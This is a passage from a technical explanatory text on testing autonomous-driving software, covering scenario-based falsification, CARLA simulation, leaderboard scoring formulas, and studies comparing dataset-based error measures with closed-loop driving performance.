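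In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used both tools to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. Their Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the start), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The car broke the requirement in 2% of 1,294 simulations. The failures formed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed.

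The requirement, G(dist > 2.5 m), was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from each side, so at the 2.5 m limit the gap between the car and the pedestrian's centre is 0.4 m if the pedestrian is directly ahead and about 1.5 m if directly beside the car. Some violations were therefore not close to collisions.

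Fremont and colleagues then drove a real car through seven of the cases on a test track, using a pedestrian dummy. The car violated the requirement in six of 23 runs. By their analysis, planning caused four of the violations and a wrong prediction caused one. The remaining one came from perception. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and this was the only run in which the car hit the dummy. A test of the whole car can find such failures without showing which part to repair, so Fremont and colleagues had to replay the recordings to find out.

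Later searches test other parts of the car. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for faults in Apollo's planner, and *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) searches for errors in a monitor that warns of collisions. The monitor uses the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to predict whether the car will collide within three seconds. A search program looks for simulated scenarios in which the monitor misses a coming collision or raises a false alarm. Cheng and colleagues retrain the monitor on these scenarios and repeat the search. On dangerous scenarios that had previously gone undetected, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 9.7 percentage points higher than with the best rival method of choosing training scenarios.

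### When a search finds nothing

A counterexample proves that the simulated car can break the requirement, but a search that finds none does not prove that the car always meets it. Dreossi and colleagues (2017) accept that nobody can expect to prove such a system correct in this way. The search may miss an error that falls between two samples, as the isolated one in Inception-v3 easily could have, or one that appears only on a road the image generator cannot draw. They suggest that the method could provide a proof if a tool could verify the car with each imaginary classifier and then systematically cover the whole region of uncertainty.

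Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show clearly how much the search method matters. They asked a large language model, GPT-5 mini, to propose inputs for simulated machines and gave it the robustness of each attempt. It ranked first or joint first on 14 of the 21 requirements, which came from an annual competition for falsification tools.

One of these was the speed limit of 120. Ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each found no violation, while the language model found one on its first simulation in all ten of its runs. It had the names of the inputs and outputs, so it could infer that full throttle would make the car go fast.

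On a requirement about gear changes, the results were reversed. The language model found no violation in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each, while random search succeeded once, after 923 simulations. FReaK, a specialised tool that learns a simplified model of the machine, succeeded every time and needed fewer than nine simulations on average. A tester who used only the language model might have concluded that the gearbox was safe, and random search alone might have led to the same conclusion about the speed limit.

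Random search does support a weaker conclusion. If 15,000 random inputs produce no violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.02% of such inputs would produce one. But that percentage applies only to inputs chosen the way the tester chose them, and real drivers do not choose theirs at random. For the speed limit, the result would be true but almost useless, since a driver who holds the pedal to the floor breaks the limit every time.

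Guided searches do not support even that conclusion, because they favour inputs that are likely to fail. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) make this point about VerifAI in *ScenicProver*. Their tool, also called ScenicProver, instead samples scenarios according to the probabilities in a Scenic program and calculates a lower bound on how often the car meets its requirement.

Their example is again an emergency brake, this time with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The brake uses the median of the three distances, so it gets a good value whenever two of the sensors are accurate. Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar for cars above a certain width and the laser in clear air. When both guarantees apply, a mathematical proof replaces testing. This is the case in 35% of the scenarios, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%. As with the region of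 uncertainty, the tester simulates only the cases that are not yet settled.

After eight hours, this combined approach showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenarios, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the car as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined approach exceeded within 15 minutes. Both figures are valid only if the Scenic program matches real traffic, and the higher one also requires the manufacturers' guarantees to be true. The simulated camera takes the true distance to the car ahead and adds a little random noise instead of processing images, so neither figure includes the errors of a real perception model.

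## CARLA and the comparison of 45 driving networks

To include the errors of a real perception model, a simulation has to produce the images that the car's cameras would capture. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), an open-source driving simulator that runs on a video-game engine, does this for whole towns with traffic and pedestrians. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used it to compare 45 neural networks that steer a car. They measured each network's error on recorded frames, let it drive in the simulator, and calculated how well the error predicted its driving performance.

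### One step of the simulation

CARLA consists of a server, which simulates the town, and a client, which runs the driving software. For tests of driving software, CARLA's *Foundations*, a page of the official documentation, recommends a mode in which the server waits for the client before each step. A step usually represents 0.05 seconds and goes like this:

1. The server renders the camera images and calculates the other sensor data for the car's current position.
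2. The client runs the driving software on these data.
3. The client sends the server a steering value between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and throttle and brake values between 0 and 1.
4. The server works out how the car moves, and also moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians.

The next images show the road from the car's new position. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* warns against steps longer than 0.1 seconds, because the physics engine then cannot calculate the motion in small enough pieces.

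Because the server waits for the model, a slow model has no disadvantage. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of camera interference with CARLA running in this way. A model that needs 0.3 seconds per image drives as if it had no delay, whereas a real car at 50 km/h would travel 4.2 m in that time.

The first version of CARLA had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. Testers can choose the sensors and the number of vehicles and pedestrians, and they can repeat the same traffic by reusing a random seed. In 2019, @marcgpuig and @germanros announced in *CARLA 0.9.4 release* that testers could also change a vehicle's mass and tyre friction.

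CARLA can also supply the correct label for every pixel in place of a perception model's output, so a tester can check whether a crash still happens with perfect perception.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues included a car with separate perception and planning in their experiments. On empty, straight roads, it reached its goal in 92% of trials in an unfamiliar town and 100% in unfamiliar weather, but in only 50% when both were unfamiliar. With both unfamiliar, the perception model failed systematically, and the planner could not find a drivable path.

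### How the leaderboard scores a drive

Research teams can submit driving software to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on a fixed set of routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula for one route:

driving score = R · P, with P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type.

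| Infraction | Coefficient | Score for a completed route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|
| hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| hitting another vehicle | 0.7 | 58.8 |
| hitting a static object | 0.6 | 62.5 |
| running a red light | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 |

A car that completes 80% of its route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light has a penalty factor of 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.476 and a score of 80 × 0.476 = 38.1.

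The score measures progress as well as safety, and the two can conflict. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route scores 50, while a car that drives faultlessly for 45% of the route and then stops permanently scores 45.

Before March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets this factor at 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that hit one vehicle in every tenth of its route scored 6.0 if it stopped after one tenth, 7.2 if it stopped after two, and 0.6 if it finished. CARLA reports that entrants noticed this and made their runs end early. Under the new formula, the same car scores 5.9 after one tenth, 8.3 after two and 12.5 at the end, so its score rises if it continues. Stopping early can still raise the score if the infractions come late. A car that would hit a pedestrian in the last tenth of an otherwise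 perfect drive scores 90 if it stops just before that tenth and 50 if it finishes.

The CARLA leaderboard applies the same penalty to a collision at 5 km/h as to one at 50 km/h, and none to a near miss. It does not penalise speeding, although it does penalise driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* therefore introduces a score that also covers weaving, keeping to the centre of the lane and obeying the speed limit. Perception errors affect the leaderboard score only if they lead to an infraction or hold the car up.

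### What the 45 networks did

Codevilla and colleagues used an earlier, simpler test. One evaluation consisted of 25 trials in which the car had to reach a destination through traffic. They followed Dosovitskiy and colleagues' procedure, which allows the car to ignore traffic lights and does not end a trial after a collision. A successful trial was therefore not necessarily safe, but the success rate correlated at 0.77 with the distance driven between infractions.

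Each network received a small camera image (200 by 88 pixels), the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and returned a steering angle. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. An automatic expert that knew the map and the position of every road user produced the training recordings. The expert also controlled the throttle and brake while the networks steered, so the experiment could not show whether a network would have braked for a pedestrian.

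The dataset test compared each network's steering angle âᵢ with the expert's angle aᵢ in N recorded frames:

mean squared error = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Codevilla and colleagues calculated this error on three kinds of recording and correlated it with the success rate. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 1 would mean that the error predicted success perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in success that the error accounts for.

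| Recording | Correlation with success rate | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| forward camera, normal driving | 0.39 | 15% |
| forward camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | 0.54 | 29% |
| three cameras | 0.77 | 59% |

These figures cover only the better half of the networks, ranked by dataset error, in a town and weather that were not in the training data. Leaving out the worst networks usually lowers a correlation, because very bad networks tend to fail both tests. But a developer choosing between candidates has normally discarded the worst networks already, so the better half is more useful to study.

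Chance also lowered the correlations. If a network succeeds half the time, its success rate over 25 trials has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Even a perfect measure of driving ability could not have predicted this variation. But this variation affected all three kinds of recording, so it does not explain why the correlation nearly doubled when the test included side cameras.

### Two networks with similar errors

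Codevilla and colleagues tested the driving of two networks with similar errors on the dataset, using the town where both had been trained. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trials.

On the recordings, both networks often steered differently from the expert, and neither was obviously better. But the network that kept crashing made one large, brief error in a turn.

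An average can hide such an error. For example, two hypothetical networks might each predict the steering for 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds of driving at ten frames a second. The first is wrong by 0.05 in every frame, alternately to the left and to the right. The second is perfect except in one turn, where it is wrong by 0.5 for ten frames in a row. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025, but the first car weaves slightly, while the second steers badly wrong for a full second of the turn.

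### Why side cameras help

The expert drives near the middle of its lane, so its forward camera records almost no views from elsewhere. If a network's steering error leaves the car pointing two degrees off course at 35 km/h, the expert's speed on straight roads, the car drifts about a third of a metre sideways every second. After three seconds it is a metre from where the expert would have been, and the network has to steer from an image unlike those in the recording. If it steers wrongly again, the error grows.

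The dataset test and the drive therefore average the network's error over different images:

dataset error = average error over the images on the expert's route

driving error = average error over the images on the network's own route

Researchers call this difference distribution shift or covariate shift. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists it first among four reasons why the results of dataset and closed-loop tests disagree. The others are that dataset tests often penalise safe alternatives to what the human driver did, that they usually leave out other road users' reactions and traffic violations, and that closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and the simulator.

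Codevilla and colleagues pointed side cameras 30 degrees to the left and right. The images resemble what the forward camera would capture if the car had turned off course, so the correct response is to steer back. Disturbing the expert's steering has a similar effect, because the recording then shows the expert recovering. A dataset test with such images measures whether a network can correct its own mistakes.

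Training with side cameras made much less difference. Networks trained with three cameras drove about as well as those trained with one, which surprised Codevilla and colleagues.

### Better error measures

Many recordings have neither side cameras nor disturbed steering. Codevilla and colleagues therefore looked for a better way to calculate the error from an ordinary forward camera. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.61. Sorting the steering angles into left, straight and right and counting the wrong answers gave 0.65. Another measure, the thresholded relative error, gave 0.64. It is the share of frames in which

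|âᵢ − aᵢ| ≥ 0.1 · |aᵢ|

so the network may be wrong by up to a tenth of the expert's steering angle. This is strict on a straight road, where the expert's angle is close to zero. Even the best networks failed it in 89% of frames.

Codevilla and colleagues suggest that these measures better capture brief, large mistakes. This cannot explain why absolute error did better, because absolute error gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does. In the example above, the absolute error is 0.05 for the car that weaves and only 0.005 for the car that misses its turn.

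They also tested whether the measures could help a developer choose between designs. For each of six design choices, such as the amount of training data, they checked in two towns whether the network with the lowest error was also the best driver. It was in 10 of the 12 cases using thresholded relative error, and in 6 using squared error. Each choice had only two to four options, so picking at random would have been right in nearly five cases on average.

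The improvement came entirely from the town where the networks were trained. There, the thresholded relative error was right six times out of six and squared error twice. In the unfamiliar town, each was right four times. Some of these cases depended on very little successful driving. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, the best network in the unfamiliar town completed two of its 25 trials, and two others completed one each.

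### nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Most end-to-end driving models now output a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller turns the path into steering and braking. The usual dataset score is now the displacement error, the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

On nuScenes, the dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, a model can get an excellent result on this measure without detecting any pedestrians. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75% of the dataset's scenarios involve simple straight driving. "Blind" models, which receive the car's past motion but no sensor data, matched the best displacement errors by continuing that motion.

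Three newer benchmarks include more of the consequences of a model's output.

| Benchmark | What the driving software receives | What its output changes |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, closed-loop test | true positions of road users, and a map | the car's position at the next step |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | real camera and lidar data | the car's simulated path for four seconds, but no later input |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | the same, plus images rendered in advance | the car's simulated path, but no later input |
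| Bench2Drive | simulated sensor data from CARLA | everything that the sensors detect next |

nuPlan tests planners rather than perception. It has both a dataset score and a closed-loop score, and they rank planners differently, as *LaWanle* (2026) notes. In nuPlan's 2023 contest, the entry with the best dataset score did poorly in the closed-loop test.

NAVSIM gives the model real sensor data once and asks for a four-second path. A simple simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

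collision · road · (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort)/12

where each term ranges from 0 to 1. If the path hits another road user or leaves the drivable area, the whole score is 0 (or half its value, for a collision with a static object). Slow driving costs much less. A path that is perfect except that it makes only 60% of the possible progress scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83.

NAVSIM also leaves out most of the easy scenes. On the full dataset, holding the same speed and direction scored 79%, against 91% for human drivers. On the harder scenes that remained, it scored 22%, against 95% for human drivers.

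Version 2 uses the same idea as Codevilla and colleagues' side cameras. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), it adds scenes in which the car is shifted sideways or rotated. The images exist before the test starts, so the model is still never given a view that its own path produced.

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, and the model's driving determines what it sees next throughout each route. *iPad* (2025) describes its 220 routes as about 150 m long, each with one safety-critical situation. The standard CARLA leaderboard had routes of 7 to 10 km, according to *AdaWM* (2025). Short routes make it easier to tell which situation a model cannot handle, but they leave less time for small errors to add up.

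### Dataset scores and closed-loop driving in 2025 and 2026

Displacement error is still a poor predictor of driving performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven models. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score on Bench2Drive. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, with an error of 0.92 m. Wang and colleagues report a weak rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, though the seven pairs of values in their table give an even weaker one of −0.14.

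NAVSIM's score did much better. Across eight models, its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

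This is strong evidence that a dataset score can rank driving models, because the models differ in design and one test uses real images and the other simulated ones. However, eight models are a small sample, and Wang and colleagues point out that repeated CARLA runs of the same model differ by about five points, so chance may account for some of the differences in ranking.

The largest exception is SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but makes less progress than the two models above it. Across all eight models, the driving score correlated at 0.83 with progress but at only 0.45 with collision avoidance, partly because every model avoided collisions in at least about 98% of scenes. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. That explanation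 is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the driving score used in this comparison omits those penalties.

Other results support dataset tests. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the method behind NAVSIM's second version, found that the method's scores correlated strongly with nuPlan's closed-loop scores. But nuPlan gives planners the true positions of road users, so the comparison did not test the effect of perception errors. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which dataset error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as models of one design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between designs.

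A dataset test may also be more useful for identifying a bad model than for choosing between good ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five models, and the one with the largest displacement error also drove worst. Among the better models, VAD had the smallest error, but UniAD drove best.

Researchers who test in simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings are less optimistic about NAVSIM. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that models with NAVSIM scores close to human level may still drive poorly in such scenes, and *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) says that improvements on dataset tests do not reliably make closed-loop driving safer. One possible reason is unrelated to perception. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a path close to the human driver's can still be hard for the car's controller to follow.

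### When the test steers for the model

Closed-loop scores can be misleading too. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller, which is supposed to follow the model's path, often steered towards the next point on the planned route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. This can hide a model's steering errors or cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

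They switched this behaviour off and retested two models on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route without an infraction. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. For comparison, they ran a program that ignored all sensor data, drove at a constant 18 km/h and steered towards the route points. It scored 48.6, almost as much as the two models with the standard controller.

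The benchmark's separate comfort score had a different fault. It counted the comfortable one-second pieces of each drive, so a car that got stuck gained another every second. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculation and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

UniAD was already last of the eight models on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, so lowering its driving score would not change the rank correlation of 0.90. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested only two of the eight, and the standard controller may also have helped some of the other six.

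## Steering networks that pass on images and leave the lane

The CARLA comparisons ranked whole models against each other. A developer may also want to know whether a network that steers accurately on images of a particular road will keep the car in its lane when it drives there. Ul Haq and colleagues tested this with three networks and found that the car often left its lane even when the network had steered accurately on the images. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the experiment with different methods and found that the image tests and driving tests mostly agreed. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies scored different images.

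### Three networks and 90 scenarios

The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public contest held by the online school Udacity. Each takes images from a forward camera and returns a steering angle. Their developers trained them on 33,808 frames of real driving. On another 5,614 real frames, Ul Haq and colleagues measured average errors of 0.85° for Autumn, 1.0° for Komanda and 1.4° for Chauffeur.

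The closed-loop tests used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Since the networks were trained on real images, the researchers first checked how accurately they steered on simulated ones. They generated 92 simulated sequences that needed roughly the same steering as stretches of the real recording. The average error differed between the real and simulated versions by 0.7° for Autumn and 0.6° for Komanda, but by 2.0° for Chauffeur, which tended to do worse on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's failures in the simulator may therefore be due to the graphics.

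The main comparison used 90 scenarios generated from 32 settings, such as the weather, the type of road and the buildings beside it. Every pair of values, such as snow and a curved road, appeared in at least one scenario. Each network was then given two tests per scenario.

In the dataset test, the simulator supplied images from a car that followed the road correctly, with the correct steering angle for each image. A network passed if its mean absolute error, the average size of its steering mistakes regardless of direction, was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and it failed if the car strayed more than about 1 m from the lane centre, which counted as a safety violation.

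| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| passed the dataset test, violated safety when driving | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| failed the dataset test, drove safely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The dataset test missed 40 of Autumn's 76 violations, 57 of Chauffeur's 72 and 53 of Komanda's 76. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three networks.

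In the paper's table, large errors in the dataset test led to severe safety violations in all but two cases, although the abstract says they "always" did. In both exceptions, the average error was just over the limit (2.6° and 2.7°) and the car barely stayed within 1 m. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that the roads were short and that the car would have drifted farther on longer ones.

The high rate of failure matters more than these two cases. The networks left the lane in 224 of 270 drives, so even if the two tests had been unrelated, about 63 of the 76 failed dataset tests would have coincided with a violation. The actual number was 74, so a large error did help predict a violation, though less than "always" suggests. Passing the dataset test was very weak evidence that a network would stay in its lane, since the networks still left it in 150 of the 194 drives where they passed.

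### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the network's steering error was below 1° in every frame of the dataset test, yet when the network drove, the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate over time.

The steering angle determines how sharply a car turns. If the front wheels stay slightly off the correct angle on a straight road, the car points farther in the wrong direction every second, and its sideways drift grows with the square of the time:

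y ≈ (v·t)² · tan δ / (2L)

Here y is the drift, v the speed, t the time, δ the steering error and L the distance between the front and rear axles. With axles 2.8 m apart and a speed of 30 km/h, a constant error of 1° to the left makes the car drift 0.2 m in one second, 0.9 m in two and 1.9 m in three. At 60 km/h, it drifts the same distances in half the time. If the error instead switched between 1° left and 1° right in every frame, the car would hardly drift, but the mean absolute error would still be 1°.

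The formula assumes that the network's steering error stays constant, but a good network steers back as the car drifts. Suppose two networks both steer 1° too far left in the middle of the lane. One of them adds 2° of steering to the right for every metre that the car drifts left. If it does so smoothly, the car settles half a metre from the centre, where the correction cancels the error. The other adds only 0.5° per metre, so the car would not settle until it was 2 m from the centre, well outside the limit.

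These two networks get the same score on images from the middle of the lane. Their scores differ only on off-centre images, like those from the side cameras in the 45-network study. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise lists accumulating errors and the ability to recover among the things that dataset tests cannot measure.

### Where the 2.5° limit comes from

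How many violations the dataset test "missed" depends on where the researchers set its limit. They wanted an error that would put the car 1 m off centre, and assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a time of 2.7 seconds, which they describe as a conservative reaction time for a driver. The car covers 22.5 m in that time, and

22.5 m · sin 2.5° = 0.98 m

This is correct for a car that travels in a straight line 2.5° off the lane's direction. But the networks output a steering angle, not a direction of travel. If the front wheels stay 2.5° off, the drift formula gives 3.9 m in 2.7 seconds. A steering error of only about 0.6° is enough for a drift of 1 m in that time.

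By that calculation the dataset test was too lenient, and a stricter limit would have caught more violations but would not have fixed the test. All three networks had average errors above 0.6° even on real recordings like those they were trained on, so nearly everything would have failed with a limit that low. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit to 1.25° changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements.

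The conversion to degrees is also uncertain. Udacity's data give steering on a scale from −1 to 1, and Ul Haq and colleagues found no statement of the unit, so they followed an earlier paper in assuming that 1 means 25°.

The weak rank correlation is more reliable evidence than the counts because it does not depend on either limit. However, the researchers capped the distance from the lane centre at 1.5 m, so all the worst drives tie, which may have weakened the correlation somewhat.

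### Searching for roads where images are enough

Simulation is slow, so knowing in advance where to trust the dataset test would save a lot of time. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for settings in which the dataset and simulation tests agree, using a program that learns if-then rules. They then simulated more scenarios that fitted each rule to check how often it held.

The best rule for agreement applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. It first seemed to hold 90% of the time, but this fell to 71% (±10 percentage points) with the extra scenarios.

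A much more reliable rule was that Autumn's two tests disagreed on curved roads, which held in about 95% of scenarios. A good dataset score for Autumn on curves is therefore no reason to skip the simulation. Chauffeur's two tests agreed in slightly more than half of the curved-road scenarios, because it steered badly on curves in both. The rules differed so much between networks that a developer could not apply one network's rules to another.

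Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that dataset tests cannot replace simulations for a network that steers. They expect dataset tests to be enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its output does not move the car.

### The same test on a model car

An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), used only Autumn and Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues repeated this earlier version and objected to three of its assumptions.

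One assumption behind the comparison of real and simulated driving was that two sequences are comparable if they need similar steering, even when their images look quite different. Another was that the correct steering angles along the simulator's ideal route can serve as labels for the network's drive. But once the network drifts from that route, it receives different images and needs different steering.

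They also objected to averaging the error over the whole scenario, because a long stretch of accurate steering can hide large errors just before the car leaves the road.

The researchers ran their own experiment with Donkey Car, an open-source kit for a small radio-controlled car with a camera, and its matching simulator. The track, printed on a mat, was 11 m long and 52 cm wide with four bends, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. They trained new copies of Autumn and Chauffeur for the real track and for the simulated one, and checked that all four could drive without leaving the road. The networks in the original study, by contrast, had learned on real roads and mostly failed in the simulator.

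To deal with the first objection, they used CycleGAN, a neural network that redraws images in the style of another collection. It turned 7,906 real images of the track into simulated-looking ones with the same view. For the networks trained on real images, the conversion changed the average error by 0.06 for Autumn and 0.02 for Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 is full steering. None of the 31 sequences showed a statistically large difference, whereas 30 of 31 did for Autumn in the original study's data. Autumn's error still changed by 0.1 or more in 61% of the sequences.

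That result supports the use of simulated images, but it was not part of the comparison of the two kinds of test, in which each network drove on the track it had been trained for.

### The last three seconds

Stocco and colleagues made the networks fail by corrupting the camera images during the drive, using 18 effects such as noise, blur and fog. Every one of these drives ended with the car off the road. They kept only the 63 frames before the car left the road, which is three seconds of driving.

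They then needed the correct steering angle for each frame. A program found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and took the angle that the human driver had used there. The training data included drives in which the human steered back from near the edge, so the program could find matches for frames in which the car was about to leave the road.

The network failed the dataset test if its average error over the three seconds was at least 0.1. Stocco and colleagues give this limit as 2.5°, as in the original study, but elsewhere they give the small car's full steering as 16°, which would make the limit 1.6°.

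For comparison, they also scored the simulated drives the original way, over the whole drive and against steering angles from a separate human lap.

| Network and car | Scoring | Failures missed | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | whole drive | 11 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 69% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | whole drive | 9 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 75% |
| Autumn, simulated | last three seconds | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
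| Chauffeur, simulated | last three seconds | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | last three seconds | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical | last three seconds | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

(For the physical Chauffeur, one cell of the published table shows two missed failures, but its totals and the text both imply none.)

The original scoring again produced no false alarms and missed more than half of the failures. The new scoring detected nearly all of the failures that the original had missed.

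Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four false alarms on the physical car and found that the network drove differently from the human, but not dangerously. In one case, the human was still correcting the car's path after taking a bend fast, while the network steered almost straight. In another, the network began to turn left a few frames earlier than the human did.

### Whether the agreement helps to predict a failure

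This was no longer a dataset test by the usual definition, because the images came from the failed drive itself and anyone who has them already knows that the car left the road. Ul Haq and colleagues asked whether errors on a well-driven route reveal that a network will fail, while Stocco and colleagues asked whether the network was making large errors shortly before it failed. A network's errors on a well-driven route may often not reveal that it will fail, even if it nearly always makes large errors shortly before it does.

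Both can be true of the same drive. A steady error of 1° moves the car towards the edge of the lane, where the network has seen fewer training images and may then make a much larger error. That larger error occurs in the last three seconds, so a recording from the middle of the lane contains only the small one.

Using the method to predict failures would be much harder, because a developer would not know which three seconds to examine and would have to check them all. On the physical car, 9 of the 36 normal cases triggered a false alarm. If that rate held for every stretch of road and the alarms were independent, a drive of ten stretches would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm.

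The agreement may be too high even as a finding about failed drives. All the failed drives had corrupted images and none of the normal ones did, so a score that only detected corruption would have done just as well. A fairer test would include drives with corrupted images in which the car stayed on the road. Such drives are easy to produce. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), a different network completed 90% of its drives in the Donkey Car simulator with artificial fog and 94% with Gaussian blur.

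The 18 normal cases for each network are also less varied than one might expect from that many, because they all came from a single lap. A lap takes about eight seconds at top speed.

It is also unclear how much the three-second window contributed to the improvement. Stocco and colleagues count 4,665 images in the 72 failed drives, about 65 per drive. If that count includes every image from those drives, the 63-frame window left out almost none of them, and most of the improvement must have come from the more accurate labels.

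The study can still help people design dataset tests. It suggests scoring short stretches separately, so that good driving elsewhere cannot hide a brief failure, and including images from near the edge of the lane, paired with the correct steering angles. It also gives developers a way to check whether the network's steering was at fault in a failed drive.

### Weighting the frames where a network is unsure

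A dataset test would be more useful if it could pick out the important frames before anything went wrong. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tried to do this by measuring how unsure a network is. They ran it several times on the same image with random parts switched off, and calculated how much its answers varied. They then gave errors on the more uncertain images a greater weight:

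weighted error = average of uᵢ^γ · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the error on image i, uᵢ is the variance of the answers, and γ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The full score combines several errors of this kind.

They compared 82 driving models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Unlike the 45 networks in the earlier CARLA study, these models controlled their speed as well as their steering. Two of the measures that had worked best in that study did worse here. The thresholded relative error correlated with the driving score at 0.56, and the count of wrong left, straight and right answers at only 0.22. The best existing measure reached 0.61 and the weighted error 0.69. The latter correlation rose to 0.80 when they estimated the uncertainty from several separate networks instead.

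These correlations may be inflated. All 82 models were variants of one design, and the researchers weakened some of them by switching off up to 30% of their connections during the test, which tends to raise a correlation. The score also has adjustable weights, and tuning them on the same models can make the score look better than it is.

Aich and colleagues also tested the idea on small real vehicles. On short courses with traffic lights and crossing toys, the weighted error was a better predictor of driving than the other measures. On longer outdoor routes, the unweighted error in steering and speed correlated better with the driving score.

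### A full-size car on a public street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made the comparison with a real car, a Volkswagen Passat. It drove at 20 km/h along a public street with bends, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. A network steered the car using camera images, while a computer added effects such as blur, glare and raindrops to the images. For the dataset test, the researchers applied the same effects to a 128-second recording from the street and measured how much the network's steering changed.

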